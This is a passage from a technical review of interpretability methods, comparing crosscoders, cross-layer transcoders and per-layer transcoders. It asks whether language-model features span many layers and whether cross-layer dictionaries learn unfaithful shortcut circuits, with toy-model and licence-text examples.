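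If layers only relayed a feature, its direction would stay the same, so drift suggests that some block has written along a new direction, partly erased the old one, or both. Some of the drift could still come from the dictionary, because a decoder vector can include components of other features that tend to occur with the main one, and those features may differ from layer to layer.

Drift also affects which methods can find a feature that spans many layers. Lindsey and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all layers of the residual stream and counted a feature as the same only if it kept the same direction. That method splits a feature into several if its direction changes across layers. A crosscoder matches features by activation instead of direction, so it still represents such a feature as a single one.

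### No natural width

Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders in which each latent reads from and writes to a window of $K$ consecutive layers. With $K = 1$ this is a set of per-layer SAEs, and with $K = 18$ it is the full crosscoder. The loss changed almost linearly with $K$ between these extremes, so no width stood out as the point where widening the window stopped being worthwhile. If most features spanned about four layers, a four-layer window would have captured most of the benefit for much less computation. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same computation.

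The decoder norms show a mixture of short, medium and long spans, which would produce this result. Someone planning an edit therefore can't rely on a standard number of layers to cover most features.

Another crosscoder from Lindsey and colleagues suggests that features span many layers but usually not the whole network. They trained it on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, which gave every latent 30 decoder norms. They then used nonnegative matrix factorisation to break these profiles of norms down into four additive patterns. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the late layers. The other two covered the middle layers, one in the smallest model and the other in the two larger ones. They chose the number of patterns, so it is weak evidence of how many bands of depth there are. But latents did tend to share regions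 of the network, each several layers wide.

### What one MLP passes on

To study what makes feature directions drift between layers, Lindsey and colleagues looked at one step of the process by training a crosscoder across a single MLP. Its latents are computed only from the residual stream that enters the MLP, and they reconstruct both that stream and the output that the MLP writes back.

The decoder norms fell into three clear groups. Some latents wrote only to the input side, so they describe features the MLP does not change. Others wrote only to the output side, so they represent features the MLP newly computes. One of these fired on words indicating uniqueness, such as "special" and "particular", and its strongest inputs were latents for individual words of this kind in specific contexts. A third group wrote to both sides, so the MLP seemed to read a feature and write it out again.

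Lindsey and colleagues took latents with 30% to 70% of their decoder norm on the output side and compared the direction in which each feature entered the MLP with the direction in which the MLP wrote it. The two directions were, on average, weakly positively related, but this varied a lot between latents. They interpret this to mean that MLPs relay many features without any nonlinear change, but along a different axis.

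If successive MLPs each rewrite a feature along a slightly different axis, that would explain why its decoder norm stays high across layers while its direction changes. Every one of those MLPs would then have contributed to the feature. But some latents in the shared group may instead represent two features that always occur together, one derived from the other. For example, an MLP might derive a preference for French word endings from a feature indicating that the text is in French.

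### Predicting what later MLPs write

CLTs test more directly whether several MLPs write the same feature. If a latent that reads the residual stream at layer 3 helps predict the MLP outputs of layers 4 to 12, then part of what those MLPs write must already be predictable at layer 3.

Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model from their largest CLT, and its results suggest that much of the MLP output can be predicted in this way. It agreed with the original model 50% of the time on selected prompts, more often than PLTs did with the same total number of latents, and agreement improved as the dictionaries grew.

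Comparing the CLT and PLTs at equal numbers of latents favors the CLT, because it had 153 decoder matrices and the PLTs had 17. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared them at equal training compute, and found that CLTs were better on some measures and about equal on others. The benefit of letting latents write to later layers seems at least to make up for the extra compute, which it would not do if MLP outputs in different layers had little in common.

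Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs for a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen, so the answer is Denmark. The average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. One path in the PLT graph had seven steps, all of them Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, latents in layer 1 replaced all of them.

The per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph is better evidence that features span many layers than the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph. Each PLT is trained independently, so its training doesn't favour latents that match those in neighbouring layers. When Copenhagen latents appear in successive PLTs, the repetition therefore can't be the result of a cross-layer decoder spreading one latent over many layers. The CLT only gives a shorter description of this repetition, which is already present in the separately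 trained PLTs.

Ameisen and colleagues also report a replacement score, which is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt through latents alone. For a prompt about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", the score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with PLTs. The completeness score, a more local measure, is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error terms. It was nearly equal for the two, at 0.80 with the CLT and 0.78 with PLTs.

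The CLT explains each step only slightly better than the PLTs do, and most of its advantage seems to come from taking fewer steps. If every step keeps about 80% of the influence, the CLT's 2.3 steps keep about 60% and the PLTs' 3.7 steps keep about 44%. These figures are fairly close to the two replacement scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. Whether shorter paths are a real gain depends on whether the skipped steps repeated the same thing.

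In the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph, the Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and then Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other through several layers. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the CLT misrepresents the model's mechanism to the extent the model works this way.

### How well the advantage replicates

Researchers from Anthropic and four other organizations repeated the comparison on two open models, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, and reported the results in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025). For GPT-2, they gave the PLTs four times as many latents per layer as the CLTs, so that both kinds of dictionary had roughly the same number of weights. CLTs still generally had higher replacement scores for the same number of active latents, though PLTs were "not dramatically worse".

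The same study investigated where the advantage comes from. If MLPs mostly copy existing features into new directions, as the results from the crosscoder across one MLP suggested, a dictionary that needs much less compute should do nearly as well as a CLT. PLTs with skip connections are one candidate, because their linear maps at layers 4, 5 and so on could copy or rotate what a layer-3 latent writes without using more latents.

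In GPT-2, these skip PLTs reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary PLTs but did not have significantly better replacement scores. In Llama they helped somewhat, though less than a CLT did. McDougall and colleagues had better results on Gemma 3 1B, where skip connections made the graphs of both transcoders and CLTs more concise. Linear relaying may therefore explain part of what cross-layer decoders capture, but apparently not all of it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say it is an open question what cross-layer connections correspond to in the underlying model.

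The advantage may also depend on the kind of network. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares the two designs on ViT-B/32, a transformer that classifies images. CLTs matched or slightly outperformed PLTs when they replaced MLP outputs only at the summary token that the classifier reads. When they replaced outputs at all tokens, the two behaved similarly, and replacing every layer with either one reduced the model's accuracy.

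### Why a model might keep rewriting a feature

Many layers may write the same feature even though the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote. One possible reason is that the vectors in the stream keep getting longer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured this growth in several families of models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the vectors grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which made them almost five times as long.

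Because of layer normalisation, what a later block receives is the feature's size relative to everything else in the stream. Suppose layer $s$ writes a feature of length $c$, no other block adds to it, and the stream grows by a factor $g$ at each layer. At layer $\ell$, the relative strength of the feature is

$$\frac{c}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert} = \frac{c}{\lVert h_s \rVert}\, g^{-(\ell - s)}$$

With $g = 1.045$, the feature's relative strength falls by half in about 16 layers and to about a fifth in 36. To keep it constant, later blocks would have to increase the feature by 4.5% per layer. By layer 41, about four fifths of the feature would then come from blocks after layer 5, although each would have written only a small part of it.

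Heimersheim and Turner's favoured explanation for the growth is that layer normalisation makes it hard to delete old information. To cancel a vector exactly, a block has to write its negative at the right size, but layer normalisation removes the stream's raw size from the block's input. It is easier to write new information at a slightly larger size, so that it outweighs the old. They describe this as a guess, but they found signs that the growth is built into the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the matrices through which attention heads write grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When they fed random vectors of a fixed size into the MLPs, those in layers 30 to 43 produced outputs that grew at the same rate as the real ones.

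Ameisen and colleagues saw the same growth in their 18-layer model and concluded that a model must actively amplify information in many layers to keep it legible.

Features that start early probably don't have to be amplified to matter late, because a late layer could pick up a faint feature by reading it with larger weights. Heimersheim and Turner cite a finding that the overall size of the reading weights stays stable with depth, so models don't seem to compensate this way in general, though individual neurons still could. In the discussion below their post, one of them suggested that a model might have "a few amplification circuits" for information it needs much later, which is far less than constantly renewing everything. The growth isn't universal either, since the norm fell in some of EleutherAI's models. Norm growth is a good reason to expect amplification of features that start early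 and matter late, but it doesn't show how many such features there are.

### Span in open dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues found the same variety of spans in their CLTs as Lindsey and colleagues had found in the crosscoder. Some latents wrote mainly to one or a few layers, others wrote strongly all the way to the final layer, and most fell in between. These CLTs describe Anthropic's own models, but open CLTs now make it possible to check other models. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and others are available for two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B-Base.

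Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, come closest to a direct measurement. In the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 CLTs, they measured how much of each latent's decoder norm goes to later layers. Latents whose weights closely match a single MLP neuron wrote less to later layers than other latents did. The cross-layer view predicts this result, because a feature that one neuron computes belongs to that neuron's layer, while a feature that neurons in several layers produce together will not closely match any of them.

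Another of Shabalin and Piotrowski's results may weaken the support this finding gives that view. They trained pairs of per-layer transcoders from different random seeds and looked for latents that appeared in both. In the smallest pair, with about 32,000 latents each, about 94% of the neuron-matching latents had a close counterpart in the other run, compared with only about 9% of the remaining latents. If CLTs behave similarly, the latents that write furthest are also the ones whose presence depends most on the random seed.

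The Qwen CLT offers indirect evidence. Zhuo and colleagues found that its active latents were spread unevenly across layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 per token, almost as many as layer 16, even though the outputs of the early layers are easy to predict. The last layers received very few, including some whose outputs are fairly hard to predict. A JumpReLU version had a similar allocation, with larger differences between layers. Early latents evidently contribute a good deal to reconstructing the outputs of later layers. However, Zhuo and colleagues connect this to a training incentive, since an early latent can write to every later layer with little extra penalty.

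McDougall and colleagues wanted to start training their multi-layer dictionaries for Gemma 3 from the latents of single-layer SAEs, but their first method kept selecting latents from different layers that represented roughly the same concept. They added a rule that skipped any latent too similar to one already chosen from an earlier layer. Their CLTs also needed fewer latents than transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on an acronym prompt. They still list it as an open problem whether persistent features can be matched across adjacent layers.

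The broad pattern therefore holds outside Anthropic's models too, in that layers repeat one another, latents that write across layers give shorter descriptions, and early latents help predict late outputs. But the evidence that norms decay slowly while directions drift still comes mainly from the 18-layer model.

### Joint computation or amplification

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that a gradual build-up in decoder norms is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but also with production at one layer followed by amplification. Later evidence favors amplification. Ameisen and colleagues describe the run of Copenhagen latents as amplification, because each latent activates the next. In their acronym example, too, attention heads bring information about a word's first letter to the final position, and the MLPs there amplify it. Norm growth is a reason to amplify a feature, but not to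 compute it independently at several layers. The case that many layers write a feature is therefore much stronger than the case that they compute it in parallel.

Both accounts rely on the assumption that a long decoder vector at some layer reflects the model and is not a by-product of training. The functional coherence results of Demou and colleagues give reason to doubt this.

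## The case that training produces the apparent span

Most of the evidence for long spans comes from latents' decoder weights. Demou and colleagues also measured which layers crosscoder latents depend on, and found far fewer than the decoder weights indicate. Another group found that early CLT latents can predict the output of a late MLP while skipping the steps the model takes to compute it. In both cases, the training loss may cause a latent to span many layers even if no single feature of the model does.

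### Reading from one layer, writing to eight

Demou and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. For each model, they trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at eight consecutive middle layers. In Gemma, which has 26 layers, these were layers 9 to 16, counting from zero.

Their first measure, norm coherence, describes how evenly a latent writes. It is the sum of the latent's decoder norms divided by the largest of them:

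$$c_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert}{\max_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert}$$

With eight layers, the result runs from 1, if the latent writes to a single layer, to 8, if it writes equally to all of them. Functional coherence has the same form but describes how evenly the latent reads. To compute it, Demou and colleagues set one layer's input to the crosscoder to zero, leave the other inputs alone, and record how much the latent's activation changes:

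$$c_i^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}, \qquad S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{z_i - z_i^{(\ell \to 0)}}{z_i}\right|\,\right]$$

Here $z_i^{(\ell \to 0)}$ is the activation with layer $\ell$ zeroed in the crosscoder's input. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The language model runs as usual, so the measure reflects the dictionary's dependence on each layer, not the model's.

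Suppose again that a latent in a three-layer crosscoder has a bias of −0.2 and decoder norms of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, which give it a norm coherence of 2.2. Suppose also that whenever it fires, the three layers contribute 1.1, 0.05 and 0.05 to its input, so its activation is 1.0. Zeroing the first layer leaves an input of 0.1, which is too small to overcome the bias, so the activation drops to zero, a relative change of 1. Zeroing either of the other layers lowers the activation to 0.95, a relative change of 0.05. The functional coherence is therefore 1.1. If the contributions had been 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the functional coherence would have been 2.0, with the norm coherence still at 2.2.

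In the standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2.

Functional coherence can overstate how evenly a latent draws on different layers, which makes this gap more convincing. If a latent only just clears its threshold, zeroing any one layer can switch it off. With contributions of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 and a bias of −1.3, the activation is 0.2, and removing any one layer brings it to zero. The functional coherence is then 3, the maximum, although the first layer supplies most of the input. This distortion raises the score, so it can't explain why the average was low.

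### What a long decoder vector measures

Norm coherence was probably high partly because nothing in training discouraged it. These crosscoders used BatchTopK, without the penalty on summed decoder norms that Lindsey and colleagues used.

A simple case makes the difference clear. Suppose a latent's activation is always 1 when it fires, and hold all the other latents fixed. Let $\mu_\ell$ be the average, over the tokens where the latent fires, of whatever the other latents leave unexplained at layer $\ell$. Without a norm penalty, the decoder vector that minimises the error at that layer is exactly $\mu_\ell$. With the summed penalty, the best vector points the same way but has length

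$$\lVert d^\ell \rVert = \max\big(0,\ \lVert \mu_\ell \rVert - \lambda/2\big)$$

If the averages at four layers have lengths 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the penalty shortens the decoder vectors to 0.85, 0.65, 0.25 and 0. The penalty removes the weakest write, whereas BatchTopK keeps it.

In both cases the decoder vector is a kind of regression coefficient. It is long at layer 15 if the stream there contains something that tends to occur with the latent. This might be the same feature, a consequence of it, or a different feature that often occurs in the same texts. So a long decoder vector is evidence that the latent predicts activations at layer 15, but much weaker evidence that the latent's feature is present there.

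An average norm coherence above 7 at the end of training could also be partly left over from initialisation. Demou and colleagues initialise the decoder for every layer with random numbers of the same variance and never rescale it. The stream in Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, and random vectors with that many dimensions differ in length by only about 2%, so the average latent has a norm coherence of about 7.8 before training begins.

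For these reasons, the result casts the most doubt on decoder norms from crosscoders trained without a norm penalty. In the crosscoders that Lindsey and colleagues trained with a penalty, most norms instead peaked at one layer and declined on either side. The penalty makes those profiles more meaningful, but it doesn't constrain which layers a latent reads from, so their latents might also depend on very few layers.

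The standard crosscoders in this comparison were also rather poor dictionaries. On Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder's mean squared reconstruction error was 3.29, compared with 1.58 for per-layer SAEs, and on three of the four models its latents were much worse than SAE latents at picking out known categories. Some of Demou and colleagues' findings may be specific to dictionaries that haven't learned much.

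### A repeated signal needs only one reader

Demou and colleagues conclude that crosscoders mostly fail to find cross-layer features. Low functional coherence alone isn't enough to show this, because a latent can detect a feature at one layer even when the model represents that feature at many.

If layer 5 writes a feature and the stream carries it unchanged through layers 8 to 15, a crosscoder trained on those eight layers has to write the feature to all eight reconstructions but can detect it from any one layer. The ideal latent could then have a norm coherence near 8 and a functional coherence of 1. Similarly, Balcells and colleagues found near-identical latents for panic in six separate SAEs. Each SAE could detect panic from its own layer, so a crosscoder would need only one of those layers to detect it.

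Weakly causal crosscoders are the extreme case of this. Those that McDougall and colleagues trained on Gemma 3 read each latent from a single layer by design, so their functional coherence would be exactly 1 on any model, even one in which every feature persisted from the first layer to the last.

Whether an unrestricted crosscoder gains from reading more layers depends on how much of the noise those layers share. If each of eight layers carried the same signal with independent noise, averaging them would cut the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or nearly three, and training should favour latents that read all eight. But neighbouring layers share most of their contents, so much of the interference at one layer remains at the next, and averaging over them gains little. The layers in this study were all neighbours, so reading only a few of them is reasonable even for features with long spans.

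Narrow reading does weaken one argument for crosscoders, which is that they match features across layers by activation. If a latent's activation comes almost entirely from layer 8, layer 15 barely affects when the latent fires, and the crosscoder is only predicting layer 15 from layer 8. A researcher would have to look for the feature separately at layer 15 to find out whether it is really there.

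### Training latents to read more widely

To get latents that depend on more layers, Demou and colleagues built a variant called the fmxcoder (factorised masked crosscoder), which makes two changes. One of them ties together the layers' weights, which a standard crosscoder learns separately. An fmxcoder computes the weight for stream coordinate $j$, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$ from three small matrices:

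$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j\,B_i\,C_\ell)$$

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. All 16,384 latents share the same eight matrices $C_\ell$, so changing one affects how every latent uses the corresponding layer. The decoder has the same structure, and Demou and colleagues chose the sizes of the small matrices so that the total number of weights matched a standard crosscoder's.

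The other change is masking. On each token, training hides each layer's activations from the encoder with probability $p$, usually 0.05, but the fmxcoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens then have at least one layer masked. A latent that reads only layer 10 fails whenever that layer is masked, while one that reads several layers loses only part of its activation.

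Functional coherence roughly doubled to 4 when Demou and colleagues combined masking and factorisation on Pythia-410M. It stayed near 2 when they masked a standard crosscoder or used factorisation without masking. In a separate sweep, functional coherence rose steadily with the masking probability, from about 2 at $p = 0$ to about 4 at $p = 0.1$, while reconstruction error increased by only about 5%.

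This sweep is good evidence that functional coherence depends on how the dictionary is trained. Pythia was the same throughout, yet dictionaries that described its activations almost equally well differed by a factor of two in how many layers their latents seemed to depend on. So a score of 2 or 4 doesn't establish whether Pythia's features are local or span the network. Masking would reward a latent for reading from many layers even if one layer wrote the feature and the residual stream only carried it forward.

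Demou and colleagues also tested how useful the latents were. For six classification tasks, such as recognising the occupation in a biography or the language of a text, they chose the single latent that best separated the classes and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The average scores were:

| Model | SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised, no masking | Factorised and masked |
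|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The unmasked fmxcoder did best on every model, although on Pythia-410M its latents read from about two layers on average, like those of the standard crosscoder. Adding masking lowered the scores by 5 to 9 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from factorisation, and latents that read from more layers weren't better at this task. Demou and colleagues attribute the drop to masking's pressure against localised latents, which suggests that some localised latents were useful.

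Some evidence does link reading from more layers with more abstract latents. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma, a latent for verbs of advocacy such as "lobbying" and "pleaded" had a functional coherence of 7.1, and one for US states and cities had 6.9. Latents for digits and for closing brackets had 1.0. These examples come from the two ends of the range, so they don't establish how strong the relationship is.

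Demou and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini label latents as semantic or surface-level. It labelled 405 latents as semantic in the standard crosscoder for Gemma and 3,319 in the masked fmxcoder. This comparison left out the unmasked version, so it can't separate the effect of reading more layers from that of factorisation. They caution that such models don't always make the distinction reliably, and note that they trained each variant only once per model and tested just one sparsity method and one dictionary size in the main experiments.

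### A circuit with a missing step

CLTs avoid the crosscoder's mismatch between reading and writing because each latent reads from only one layer. However, a latent may write to later layers as a shortcut. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this in a hand-built toy model. In that paper, a description of a model is faithful if its steps are the steps the model takes.

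The toy model has two MLPs, no attention and four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first MLP has four neurons, which check for the four ways in which a pair can differ:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

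The second MLP has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), $e$ and $g$ are 1 and $f$ and $h$ are 0, so $i$ is 1. If $c$ and $d$ were equal, $g$ and $i$ would both be 0. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. This is a multi-step computation because the second MLP uses only what the first one wrote.

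Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The PLT for the second MLP learned to read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and to fire when both pairs differed, as the real neuron does. But with enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer latents.

The CLT turned the computation into a lookup table built entirely from its first-layer latents. Only eight of the 32 ever fired. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected a match in one of the pairs and cancelled the corresponding outputs.

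An attribution graph built from this CLT would have arrows from the inputs to the intermediate results and from the inputs to the answer, but none from the intermediate results to the answer. The two MLPs would appear to work in parallel, as in cross-layer superposition. In the real model, however, cutting the connection between the MLPs destroys the answer.

In a CLT for the toy model, a latent that recognises (1, −1, 1, −1) writes to both layers, so its decoder norms make it look like a feature that spans both. The model itself has no such feature. It has $e$ and $g$ after the first MLP and $i$ after the second, so the apparent span comes entirely from the CLT's dictionary.

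A lookup table is easy to learn here because the problem is tiny. With $n$ pairs instead of two, the two-step circuit needs $2n + 1$ neurons, while a table with one latent for each true case needs $2^n$ latents. For ten pairs, that is 21 neurons compared with 1,024 latents. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger problems, which would force a CLT to represent the intermediate steps.

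### The price of writing to more layers

Lange and colleagues argue that the toy result reflects a general incentive created by the concatenated norm in Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty. A latent that writes to 16 layers with decoder vectors of length 1 has a concatenated norm of $\sqrt{16} = 4$, while 16 latents that each write to one layer have norms that add up to 16. Once a latent is active, making it write to further layers therefore adds much less to the penalty than activating new latents there.

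The tanh function in the penalty further favors a single latent that writes to many layers. If the penalty for a decoder vector of length 1 is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$ at a given activation, then the penalty for one latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers is $\tanh(4) \approx 1.00$, while the total for 16 separate latents is about 12.2. Training will therefore favor the single early latent if it can predict the later MLP outputs reasonably well, whether or not the model computes them in one step.

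Training favors latents that span several layers even more strongly under the fixed budget used by Zhuo and colleagues, where writing to more layers adds no penalty and also moves a latent up the ranking.

The same discount lets a CLT describe a persistent feature with a single latent, as its designers intended. Lange and colleagues see a trade-off, because a latent that follows a real feature from layer 0 to layer 10 can have the same decoder norms as one that skips nine layers of computation.

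### Early layers in larger models

If CLTs take shortcuts in real language models, a disproportionate share of their active latents should be in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on GPT-2 small with 10,000 latents per layer, and layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents per token as later layers. They trained PLTs in the same way, summing the loss over all layers so that they were also trained jointly. The PLTs had similar numbers of active latents at every layer, so the CLT's imbalance doesn't come simply from early activations being harder to describe.

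For Gemma 2 2B, they used dictionaries trained by other groups and built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts. They then added up the positive edge weights from each layer's latents, moving through the network layer by layer. With per-layer transcoders, the cumulative total grew roughly linearly with depth. With the cross-layer transcoder, latents in layers 0 and 1 accounted for nearly all of the total.

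The shortcut theory predicts this imbalance, but we should expect roughly the same imbalance if the CLT is working properly. When a feature appears early and later MLPs amplify it, a good CLT assigns all of those writes to the early latent, while a PLT spreads them over many layers. We therefore can't use the imbalance to distinguish a shortcut from a feature with a long span. To show that the CLT is taking a shortcut, we would also need evidence that the model computes something new in the layers the CLT skips.

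The imbalance also varies between models and training methods. Across layers 5 to 27 of Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, the number of active latents a layer received correlated at 0.85 with how hard that layer was to reconstruct when every layer had an equal budget. The incentive Lange and colleagues describe is also the one Zhuo and colleagues suspect gives the first few layers their large share, but in Qwen it evidently doesn't override all other factors.

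Better scores on the usual tests wouldn't rule out shortcuts. Zhuo and colleagues got a replacement score of 0.617 with a shared budget and 0.577 with an equal budget in every layer. But the CLT in the Boolean model has no reconstruction errors, so it would get a perfect score even though its graph omits a step.

### Two accounts of a software licence

Lange and colleagues looked for a missing step in Gemma 2 2B using the text of the MIT licence, a standard software licence that appears in many code repositories. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. It might have memorised the whole phrase, or it might rely partly on general knowledge of English.

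In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents combine to produce the answer. One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. This suggests that the model narrows the options using ordinary grammar and adds a correction from its memory of the licence.

The CLT also had latents that promote forms of "sell", but Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb-list group. The CLT's important latents got most of their inputs directly from latents in layers 0 and 1 that either identify particular tokens or fire almost everywhere. A researcher reading this graph would conclude that the model looks the phrase up.

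To check that the verb-list latents were more than a quirk of the PLTs, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The latents fired where expected in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. Steering against the latents made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". Lange and colleagues also tried the same edit on a licence they had made up, and it produced words like "publishing" and "printing".

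These results are good evidence that Gemma responds to a verb-form direction in many contexts, which is hard to explain with a circuit specific to the MIT licence. They are weaker evidence that Gemma relies on that direction when it completes the real licence, because a model can respond to a push along a direction it wouldn't otherwise need. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT might be right in this case, and that the PLTs might show intermediate structure that the model doesn't have.

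PLTs can misdescribe a mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder on a layer that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate. The transcoder normally recovered the correct solution, which uses two latents per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values. Olah then made one input, with ones in its first three coordinates, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder added a latent that detected this input and produced the layer's output for it, although the layer had memorised nothing. Handling the input with one latent instead of three made the description sparser.

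Olah found that such latents form only when there is both repeated data and pressure towards sparsity. The MIT licence is heavily repeated text, so either kind of dictionary might exaggerate how much the model relies on memory when processing it. General grammar still appeared in the PLTs, which makes the explanation based on them somewhat more believable, but that explanation isn't a ground truth for judging the CLT.

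There is still a reason to trust PLTs more on this point. Olah notes that a transcoder has limited freedom to depart from the model, because it has to match the real MLP output after a single nonlinear step. A CLT has more freedom because one of its latents can predict an MLP output ten layers later in a single nonlinear step, even though the model may have used many steps to produce that output.

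Olah suggests training transcoders to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. In his toy model, this removed the memorising latent, though it slightly distorted the remaining latents. Comparing Jacobians would also reveal the missing step in the Boolean model. When the answer is true, the second MLP's output changes with whichever of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ are positive, but the CLT's prediction of that output doesn't depend on any of them.

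### Replies and a trial of one remedy

One reader of the study, who thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, asked for inputs on which the toy CLT gives a different answer from the model, such as values other than 1 and −1. With $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the hand-built circuit computes $e = 3$ and $i = 2$, so its output indicates that both pairs differ when only one does. A lookup table fitted to the original 16 inputs would not necessarily make the same mistake.

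Lange welcomed the test but thinks faithfulness requires more. Two systems could multiply any pair of numbers correctly even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in schools. *How far can observation take us*, a separate essay on choosing between candidate circuits, likewise concludes that comparing inputs and outputs isn't enough to single one out, even on inputs far outside the training data.

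Another reader pointed out that a single MLP could have solved the Boolean task, and asked whether it matters that the CLT uses one step. Lange replied that a CLT is meant to explain how the original model solved the task, and the original model used two steps. When the same reader suggested that the licence example might be an isolated miss, Lange answered that the loss encourages such misses and that the group was working on more cases. For now, there is more evidence that the incentive is general than that it distorts any particular circuit in a large model.

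Lange and colleagues considered the most promising short-term remedy to be summing the decoder norms for each layer instead of taking the norm of the concatenated vector. In the earlier example, the latent that writes to 16 layers would have a norm of 16 instead of 4. Hansen had tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active latents were distributed over the layers. It also widened the range of decoder norms, which made the scaling constant inside the tanh harder to set.

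The tanh may explain why so little changed. For a strongly active latent, it turns a norm of 4 into a penalty of 0.999 and a norm of 16 into a penalty of 1.000. The sum makes a real difference only when the latent is weakly active. If the activation is a twentieth as large, the penalties are about 0.20 and 0.66, and 16 separate latents would have a total penalty of 0.80. Hansen's trial is therefore a poor test of whether penalizing each layer in full would stop the shortcuts, because the tanh penalty hardly increases once a latent is strongly active.

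Lange and colleagues also suggest allowing latents to write only to the next few layers. For an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers per latent would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. The limit should prevent the longest jumps, but it would also split any feature that really spans 20 layers into several latents. Researchers would then be unable to observe a span longer than the limit they had chosen.

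### Literal and isomorphic accounts

Lindsey and colleagues had raised the general issue when they introduced crosscoders. They describe the progression from neurons to SAE latents to crosscoder latents as a gradual move away from the literal model. Each step hides incidental details of how the network arranges a computation, but also takes the description further from what the network does. They call a description isomorphic to the model if, with error terms added, it predicts the same activations at every layer. They think the simplicity of such a description will probably justify its drawbacks.

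In the Boolean example, the CLT reproduces the model exactly on all 16 inputs, without error terms. But if the input is (1, −1, 1, −1) and a researcher removes $e$ from the stream after the first MLP, the second MLP computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 - 1) = 0$, and the answer changes from true to false. The CLT still predicts 1, because its active latent read the input before the first MLP ran. An edit acts on the model itself, so a description that accounts for every activation can still be wrong about what the edit will do.

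## When representations in different layers count as one feature

Some of the disagreement over features that span many layers arises because people define "the same feature" differently. A crosscoder latent might fire on the same texts across layers but have different directions at layers 5 and 15 and feed different computations at each. It counts as one feature if the criterion is the same inputs, but as several if the criterion is the same direction or the same causal role.

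### Direction, inputs and causal role

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) treated representations in different layers as one feature if they shared a direction. They fitted a single dictionary to vectors from all layers of BERT, a 12-layer model that reads a whole passage at once, so each dictionary element has the same direction in every layer. For each element and layer, they averaged the 1,000 largest activations, and the averages rose and fell smoothly with depth. They concluded that a strong early feature fades gradually as other features join it.

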